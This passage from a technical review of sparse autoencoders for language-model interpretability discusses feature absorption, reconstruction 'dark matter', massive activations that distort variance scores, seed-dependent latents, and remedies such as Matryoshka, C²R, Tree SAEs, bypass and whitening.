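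At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true feature directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would favor the wrong dictionary. In a smaller test with two of five features present on average, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. Correcting the L0 later doesn't always help. When they started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but an SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features.

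Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for it using the average similarity between decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features have similar directions. In the synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, small groups of latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features.

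The similarity measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because it barely changes over a wide range in some layers. The first-letter tests also favored lower values, between 25 and 100 depending on the layer. The best L0 differed between letters, so there may be no single L0 that suits every feature.

### What the remedies cost

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by penalizing gaps in where the parent latent fires. If the parent latent is in the first group of latents and the child latent is in a later one, the first group can't reconstruct the parent direction on its own when the parent latent fails to fire on "lion". But the first group is in effect a very small SAE, so it is prone to hedging.

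Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance hedging and absorption by changing how much each group's loss counts. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can cancel out. With one parent and three children in synthetic data, a weight of 0.25 on the first group's loss gave a nearly perfect result. In Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on splitting, classification and one test of targeted edits, and kept absorption low. Larger weights did better on a second editing test, which they couldn't explain. They also found that a single weight can't always balance every feature.

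Jin and colleagues' method, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization), instead adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. Suppose a batch contains "lion" and 24 other words that start with L. The L1 penalty is 26 with separate latents and 25.4 with absorption, so training with L1 encourages absorption. C²R squares each latent's values, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. These roots sum to √25 + √1 = 6 for separate latents and √24 + √2 ≈ 6.3 for absorption. C²R applies this penalty to each latent and the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and multiplies it by the square of their cosine similarity. In the example, that factor is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 for absorption.

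The table shows Jin and colleagues' results for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five training runs. OrtSAE, another design, penalizes similarity between decoder directions. "Remaining damage" is how far the model's output probabilities move when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, as a percentage of how far they move when zeros replace them.

| Design | Absorption rate | Remaining damage |
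|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 3.8% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Matryoshka's absorption rate in this test is clearly lower than C²R's, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best. Their claim holds only among designs that reconstruct as well as BatchTopK. Matryoshka does about 6% more damage than BatchTopK, a small increase given that it removes four-fifths of the absorption. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is small compared with the variation between runs. All of these rates come from the first-letter test, so a design that does well here may still absorb other kinds of features.

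The main risk with C²R is suppressing real features whose directions happen to be similar, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that rare latents are pushed little because the penalty grows with the latents' values. But the penalty adds the values of both latents in a pair, so a rare latent whose direction resembles a common one's would still be pushed strongly away from the common one. They report that more than 99% of latents stayed in use, but this doesn't show whether any rare features were lost.

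*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can activate only when that parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels also have to reconstruct the activation on their own. If the "starts with L" latent is the parent of the "lion" latent, it must be active whenever the "lion" latent is, although its activation could still be weak. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to the parents that have accumulated the most loss.

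On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback was more dead latents. Moving dead latents to new parents helped. In one run that combined this with the auxiliary loss at every level, the share of dead latents fell close to zero. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues applied that loss only to the top level, which left more latents dead but improved reconstruction.

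The result also depends on each latent having the right parent. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for political parties always activated together with one for times and dates, although the "time" latent was only weakly active on those inputs. Activating together is therefore poor evidence that one feature is a special case of another. A Tree SAE lets a latent activate only when its parent is active, which prevents gaps in the parent's activations. But if a latent has the wrong parent, it will miss its own feature whenever that parent is inactive.

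## What is in the part of the activation that is not reconstructed?

Absorption and hedging distort latents that an SAE has learned, but every SAE also fails to reconstruct some of the activation. This dark matter would be less of a concern if larger dictionaries kept reducing it toward zero. When Gao and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against dictionary size, the data fitted a power law substantially better once they added a constant, meaning an error that no number of latents would remove. For GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, of which k are active, their fitted FVU is approximately

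$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) \approx 0.61\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\, k^{-0.085}$$

With 128 active latents, the formula gives an FVU of 28% for a million latents and 23% for 16 million. It gives 18% for an infinite number, but that extrapolates far beyond any SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. They hadn't been sure that there should be such a floor, but suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which is much harder for an SAE to model.

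Chris Olah gave a different reason to expect a limit in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He thought that the vast majority of features might be rare, and that those below some frequency, which he called "dark matter", might be impossible to find without a much more efficient method.

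Olah used "dark matter" to refer to features, while Engels and colleagues use it for unexplained variance, and these may not match. Suppose a model has one feature for a neighborhood and one for each of a hundred places in it. If each place feature is active a hundredth as often as the neighborhood feature, and just as strongly, the place features together have as much variance as the neighborhood feature. But in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the rarest half of the features had less than 1% of the total variance. Rare features could therefore make up much of the reconstruction error or almost none of it. Olah also remarked that rare features are less important because they are uncommon, which is true only of their average effect.

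### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

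They began by predicting the size of the error. A linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of the error, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. To see why missed features could produce this result, suppose that all features have perpendicular directions yᵢ of length one and that each has a constant strength sᵢ when present. If the error consists only of missed features, a suitable probe a predicts its squared length exactly:

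$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_{i\ \text{missed and present}} s_i^2 = a \cdot x, \qquad a = \sum_{i\ \text{missed}} s_i\, y_i$$

The prediction becomes less accurate when strengths vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, the correlation between the prediction and the true value falls to 0.90. (Engels and colleagues give 0.73, but their own formula yields 0.90.)

This result is only weak evidence of missed features. For example, if SAEs reconstructed computer code badly, a probe that detected code would predict larger errors, whatever those errors contained. Predicting the whole error vector is a harder test because it requires predicting the error's direction as well as its size. In the four-token example from the first section, the error was always (0, x₂), where x₂ is the activation's second entry. This is a linear function of the activation, so a linear regression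 would predict it perfectly. The same is true whenever the missed features lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned ones.

For real SAEs, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, and less in SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The regression captured more than shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if the regression had captured only this shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

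### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error into a linear part, Bx, and a remainder r:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about constant as the number of latents grew at a fixed L0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small SAE has an FVU of 30% and the regression predicts half of its error, so the linear and nonlinear parts are each 15% of the activation's variance. If a larger SAE has an FVU of 20% and the regression predicts a quarter of its error, the linear part has shrunk to 5% but the nonlinear part is still 15%. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the number of latents grew, though there were few SAEs to compare.

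To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources. The first is absent features, which have no latent yet, perhaps because they are rare or because other latents are tiling a manifold. These should produce mostly linear error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a dense component, variation that no small set of directions can capture, such as noise. Much of this should also appear as linear error, but adding latents won't remove it. For example, an SAE would miss almost all of the variation spread over 100 dimensions in Ma and colleagues' theorem, so a linear regression could recover it. The third is "introduced error", which the SAE creates when it gives latents the wrong values or directions. Because an SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation, this error should be mostly nonlinear.

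When they extrapolated their curves, total error leveled off above the nonlinear error. If the trend continues, even an extremely large SAE would have some linear error left, which they attribute to the dense component.

The same pattern held for individual tokens. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Larger SAEs therefore tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do, which is a sign of systematic failure. This doesn't prove that they miss the same features, because a token with unusually many features would be hard for any SAE to reconstruct.

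### Can a linear regression identify missed features?

Engels and colleagues tested the split on data whose true components they knew. In place of activations, they used an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. They removed some latents to imitate absent features, added random noise before the SAE to imitate the dense component, and added random noise after it to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated closely with the true values, at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error.

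But the method failed on sums of random directions. The data had 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 present at a time. Removing some of them should have produced no nonlinear error, yet the regression left a good deal unexplained, most when an intermediate number were removed. The researchers suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have.

Superposition alone can cause such a failure. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, each present on 1% of inputs. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for the first feature and none for the second. When only the second is present, h is −1 and the SAE returns 0, so the entire error comes from the missed feature. Yet the best linear prediction from h explains only about half of the error's variance. Engels and colleagues' method would label the other half nonlinear,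 even though adding a latent for the second feature would remove all of it.

Some of the nonlinear error in real SAEs could therefore also come from missed features. But that part should shrink as dictionaries grow, so it can't explain why the total stays constant unless some other error grows to replace it. The constant total is therefore a better reason than the failure of the linear prediction to suspect a problem that more latents won't fix.

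### Do the two parts behave differently?

If linear error contains more unlearned features than nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it better. Engels and colleagues took an SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. They then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use the descriptions to predict when the latents would activate. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents from the SAE trained on linear error.

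Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two quantities that supposedly have different origins. Explaining 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error also doesn't prove that the error contains features, because even dictionaries that stay close to random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well.

The researchers repeated the error-size test separately on the linear and nonlinear parts. A probe predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error, as expected if the linear error contains more features with roughly perpendicular directions.

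The nonlinear error might come from an encoder that chooses the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary fixed and searches step by step for a better combination of latents for each activation. With the same number of active latents as the original encoder, gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part. This suggests much of the nonlinear error comes from using so few latents at a time, though a step-by-step search can miss the best combination.

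SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted the error somewhat better. In a transformer, an activation is the sum of the previous layer's activation and what the current layer adds. Reconstructions of these two components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. Using these predictions could slightly reduce the error terms that researchers have to include when they trace a behavior through SAE latents. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is partly circular because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction.

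Finally, the team added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much this reduced the extra loss caused by splicing the reconstruction into the model. Each part reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps helped slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions.

### From missing variance to missing features

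None of these tests shows that the linear error consists of quiet features that the model uses. The linear error includes the dense component, which may not consist of features at all. The part that comes from absent features need not come mainly from quiet ones, because features with more variance contribute more to the error.

The splicing test comes closest to measuring use, but the same average increase in loss could come from thousands of features with slight effects or from a few that are vital in unusual contexts. Researchers could get better evidence by finding a direction in the linear error for which the SAE has no latent, removing it from the original activations, and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Engels and colleagues didn't try this, so their results are better evidence that unlearned structure exists than that it is important.

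### Training on a single subject

If some of the linear error comes from features that were too rare to get a latent, making those features more common in the training data should reduce it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs.

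The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and did less damage to the model's predictions. A linear regression also predicted less of their reconstruction error. The medical SAEs' latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. Example latents from a Gemma Scope SAE on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

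This result is what the earlier calculations predict for features that become more frequent. It also suggests that at least some linear error comes from features an SAE could have learned with the same number of latents.

However, the comparison favored the medical SAEs, because any SAE should do better on the kind of text it was trained on. It doesn't show how much of their advantage came from learning rare medical features and how much from adapting to a narrow, uniformly formatted set of exam questions.

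The nonlinear results are also hard to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs and describe these SAEs' remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. But they define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so a higher value means the nonlinear error was larger relative to the activations. Either the medical SAEs reduced linear error but increased nonlinear error, or the paper describes the measure incorrectly.

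One paper concludes from low linear error that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. But medicine, for example, has its own rare features, such as unusual drug interactions, and an SAE could miss these and still have low linear error.

### Is the error unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported evidence that SAE reconstruction errors harm a model more than their size would suggest. In GPT-2 small, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions changed the predicted probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. SAEs might therefore be losing the features that the model depends on most.

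In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the gap but questioned the comparison. A completely random push is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A fairer baseline would push the activation in a direction along which activations normally vary.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already tried something similar in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. They pushed an activation x toward a target t, which was either another real activation or a random one with the same mean and covariance as real ones. This push is in the direction t − x, so it partly erases the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that subtracting x increases the effect on the output whether the target is real or random, so they used the difference between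 two other activations, t₁ − t₂, instead. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying that he was less confident in its finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to pushes toward real activations.

With the new baseline, most of the gap disappeared. In tests on about two million tokens, SAE errors generally had a similar effect to equally large perturbations along t₁ − t₂, although this varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values. Using random vectors with matching covariance for t₁ and t₂ instead of real activations made little difference.

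These results contradict the claim that SAE errors are exceptionally harmful, at least in GPT-2 small, but the errors may still do some harm and contain features. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features, some added and others removed. An error made of missed features with typical effects should therefore do about as much damage as pushing an activation along such a difference. The revised comparison is evidence that especially important features are not concentrated in the average error, but the SAE could still be missing many ordinary ones.

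Another of Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments didn't depend on the disputed baseline. They applied the same random pushes to real activations and to random ones, and the output changed less for the real activations. Small pushes to a real activation hardly changed the output, as if the activation were at the center of a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested whether activations assembled from SAE latents also have plateaus. When the combinations reproduced statistical and geometric properties of the latents, GPT-2 responded to them more as it does to real activations, but the plateaus were still missing. The plateaus may depend on something in the part of the activation that SAEs don't reconstruct, or on how latents combine in real text, which the artificial activations only approximated.

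## Can a high reconstruction score hide poor coverage of low-variance directions?

In the middle layers of many language models, one direction holds almost all of the activations' variance. An SAE that reconstructs that direction well can have a very low FVU even if it reconstructs the other directions much worse.

### Massive activations

The cause is a few very large entries in the activation vector, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls "massive activations". Each has a magnitude that is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations were always in the same two entries of the vector, and they occurred only at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly after one early layer, stayed nearly constant through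 the middle layers and shrank in the last few.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to one entry in the input to a particular feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. When that entry is extreme enough, the feed-forward network outputs massive values.

Models depend on these numbers, although they contain almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive entries in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity rose to infinity. When they set the entries to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47, so the entries act as constants. They also cause later layers to direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them, which is called an attention sink.

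An activation entry that is very large on a few tokens and ordinary on the rest has a very high variance. Suppose one entry is 2,000 on one token in 100 and near zero otherwise, while each of the other 4,095 entries has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first entry has a variance of 2,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 39,600, and the others have a combined variance of about 1,000, so one direction accounts for 97% of the total variance. This direction is in effect a rare but very strong feature, a combination that the synthetic tests left out. SAEs use dozens of latents to represent it.

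### How one direction hides the rest

For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has entries, with 64 active at a time. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In these layers the first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance.

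The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of the error, so the two squared errors add up. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

where each term on the right compares the error in some directions with the variance in those same directions. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 so well that it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

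$$\mathrm{FVU}_{rest} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w}$$

The usual score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w), which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs for this model had an FVU of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

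| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAEs look about twelve times as accurate as the GPT-2 SAEs, but they miss more than twice as much outside PC1. Each token's position along PC1 would alone explain 99.89% of Qwen's variance, so everything else the 14,336 latents captured could raise that by less than 0.1 percentage points.

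The corrected score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it still weights the remaining directions by their variance. The variance outside PC1 is much more spread out. In Qwen, the next 64 principal components explain only about 40% of it, so no single direction could dominate the corrected score as PC1 does the uncorrected one. An SAE could still miss the lowest-variance directions entirely with little effect on the corrected score.

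Several widely used SAEs largely avoid the problem. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 had median ratios between the two FVUs of only 1.02 to 1.05, although the ratio reached 1.56 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length, and one of them had a ratio of 10.9 when measured on the original scale. The Qwen Scope SAEs, made for newer Qwen models, were trained without the tokens that have the longest activations. In the early and middle layers, the ratio was about 1.03 when those tokens, about 0.8% of the total, were excluded, and between 92 and 220 when they were included. With them included, the SAEs' squared error at one early layer exceeded the total variance. Dropping these tokens makes the score accurate for ordinary text, but the resulting SAE can't reconstruct the tokens left out of its training.

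### Latents that change with the random seed

Massive activations also distort the choice of which latents to study. The explanation starts with how much an SAE depends on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data with different seeds and matched their latents by the rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used. Only 42% of latents had a match in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries matched less well, and SAEs with an L1 penalty matched better than TopK SAEs.

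Many of the unmatched latents had descriptions that predicted their activations well, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. This suggests that some misses are random, and that a second SAE could fill some of the gaps in the first. But a good description is only weak evidence that a latent represents a real feature, because Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionaries also did well on the same kind of test.

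A latent that doesn't recur may also represent something that the other SAE has divided up differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. Together, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to use different directions within it.

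Unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments and punctuation. To compensate for the lower frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The least reproducible latents in a dictionary therefore tend to be rarer and to have small individual effects.

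Delisle and Tan found the opposite for the most important latents. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. In five of their models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This reversal comes from a few dozen unusual latents. Across the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' result.

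### Latents that cancel

These latents rebuild PC1 together. Each has a direction that points only partly along PC1, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel. In the simplest case, v is the direction of PC1, u is any direction perpendicular to it, and two latents have the directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

To rebuild a value of 1 along v, each latent takes the value 1/(2 cos θ), and the two u parts cancel exactly. If cos θ = 0.2, each latent has a value of 2.5. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, because the reconstruction has lost PC1. Removing only one leaves an error of 6.25, of which 6 comes from the other latent's uncancelled u part. Either latent therefore looks more important when removed alone than the two do when removed together.

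Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction. Its latents would have a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the first pair, far below the threshold for a match. TopK does not favor one solution over another, because it limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are.

Real SAEs used 38 to 106 of these latents, about 1% of those in use, and these latents almost never recurred. To test for cancellation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, but in four of the most affected models it did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Most of the latents' apparent importance therefore came from their removal upsetting the balance among the latents.

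An L1 penalty should discourage this, because it penalizes large values. In the example, the penalty would be 1 for a single latent pointing along PC1, but it is 5 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a suitable L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost the same number of active latents. Ordinary L1 SAEs, without TopK, reached 95–100% in all eight models tested.

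However, the penalty didn't work quite as the simple example predicts. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE. They still filled most of the top 50, but were now similar across runs. The penalty lowered the error outside PC1 by only about 0.5%, so making the top latents reproducible barely improved coverage.

The result depends partly on the choice to zero a latent, which is an extreme edit. When the researchers instead replaced a GPT-2 latent's nonzero values with other values it normally takes, 83% of the top 50 recurred without any change to training, compared with only 28% in Pythia-1.4B.

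### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the original component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. In the models where the most important latents had been the least reproducible, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

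Coverage improved much less, except in Qwen, where bypass cut the error outside PC1 by 33.9% and the splice cost by 43.8%. In the other eight models, it cut the error by 0.8–4.9% and the splice cost by 0.6–10.6%. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. The Qwen SAE also used about 27 this way on ordinary tokens, compared with 3 for GPT-2 and 1 for Pythia-1.4B, so bypass could free far more of its capacity. Bypass uses one extra number per token, but nearly all of Qwen's improvement in coverage remained when the researchers reduced the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate.

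Even with bypass, the SAEs left 11% to 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. This suggests that in most models, PC1 hid this error in the overall score but caused little of it.

There is good evidence that small SAE errors in low-variance directions affect the model's predictions. Bypass leaves almost no error along PC1, so nearly all the remaining damage to predictions must come from errors in the other directions. That damage ranged from 0.06 nats in Qwen to 0.21 in Pythia-6.9B, where an SAE that missed only 1.3% of the total variance still raised perplexity by 24%. These results don't identify the features involved, and some of the damage may come from errors that the SAE introduces rather than features it leaves out.

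Classification results also suggest that most of the useful information lies outside PC1. Removing PC1 from the activation changed the accuracy of probes on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, by at most 0.2 percentage points. Probes given PC1 alone were 38–40% accurate, about half the accuracy of probes given the full activation.

PC1 still affects the models' predictions, though. In GPT-2, replacing every token's PC1 value with the overall average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73, but using the average for each token's position in the text raised the loss to only 3.933. GPT-2's predictions depend on the large value at the first token, but that value hardly varies with the text's content. In Qwen, even using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, because massive values also occur at later tokens.

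For an existing SAE, researchers can leave PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. This also helped them choose more useful latents in an editing test, where they tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. With the ordinary ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After leaving out the PC1-aligned latents, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

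### Where the problem is smaller

PC1 held the smallest share of the variance in the Gemma models, and 87–92% of their top latents already recurred without bypass. The effect also varies by layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and the most important latents were highly reproducible.

In some models, PC1 dominates mainly because of the first token. Leaving that token out reduced PC1's share from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and hardly at all in Qwen. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage in their study of SAE dark matter, which should have removed most of this effect from their Llama results.

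The short passages in these experiments also made the problem look worse than longer ones would have. Each passage had at most 128 tokens, so first tokens made up more than 1% of the data. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, Delisle and Tan found that lengthening the passages from 128 to 2,049 tokens reduced PC1's share from 88% to 33% and the ratio between the two FVUs from 8.1 to 1.5.

Bypass also left most of the overall dependence on the seed in place. With it, between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred across seeds, about the same range as without it.

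### Giving every direction the same variance

Whitening goes further than bypass by rescaling all the principal components to have equal variance. If E contains the principal directions and D their variances, the whitened activation is

$$y = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

where μ is the average activation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The accuracy of classifying text with a single latent rose by about five percentage points, from 76% to 81% for L1 SAEs and from 75% to 81% for TopK. L1 SAEs also did much better on two tests of targeted edits, but TopK showed no significant change.

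Reconstruction got worse. Explained variance fell by about four percentage points. The damage to the model's predictions, measured as a share of the damage from replacing activations with zeros, rose from 2.0% to 4.6% for L1 and from 1.0% to 3.2% for TopK. That damage more than doubled in both cases, although Sarawatula and Klindt call the drops in reconstruction quality modest.

Whitening could help an SAE learn low-variance features, but it multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100 whether the variation represents a drug allergy or is just noise. Many low-variance directions may have no effect on the output, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small network, and an SAE that treats all directions equally will waste latents on them. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this may explain the worse reconstruction.

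Their SAEs may not have treated all directions equally. According to their description, they converted the output back to the original scale before computing the reconstruction error, so an error of a given size in whitened units would still have added more to the loss in a high-variance direction. The better classification results may come from giving the encoder inputs that are easier to learn from. Cui and colleagues also reported more interpretable latents after giving high-variance dimensions extra weight, which is nearly the reverse of whitening, so we can't use interpretability scores to decide which weighting is right.

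Delisle and Tan compared whitening with bypass. In Qwen, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39% and bypass cut it by 38%, but whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening slightly increased the error outside PC1.

Their whitening was mild. To avoid magnifying tiny variances without limit, they added one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every direction's variance before rescaling. In Qwen, that addition is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so the procedure mostly shrank PC1 and left the low-variance directions with little variance. It therefore doesn't show how full whitening would affect features in Qwen's lowest-variance directions. To keep noise from taking up latents, Sarawatula and Klindt suggest removing it before whitening, or replacing the reconstruction error with the model's own prediction loss.

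## Are features that matter for behaviour among those lost?

Researchers can test whether an SAE loses a property that the model uses, if they already know about the property. They first find its direction in the model's activations without an SAE, usually with a linear probe. Then they show that the model uses the property, for instance by changing the activations along that direction and checking that the output changes. Finally, they check whether a probe can still detect the property from the SAE's reconstruction, and from a few of the SAE's latents.

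| Probe on the raw activation | Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on a few latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | A few latents represent the property |
| Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | The property survives, scattered over many latents |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The SAE has lost some of the property |

The middle row is possible because the reconstruction is a linear function of the latents. A linear probe with weights w gives the reconstruction the score

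$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{dec}^\top w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{dec}$$

which is also the score of a probe on the latents with weights W_decᵀw. Whatever a linear probe can read from the reconstruction, another can read from the full set of latents, but perhaps not from any 10 of them.

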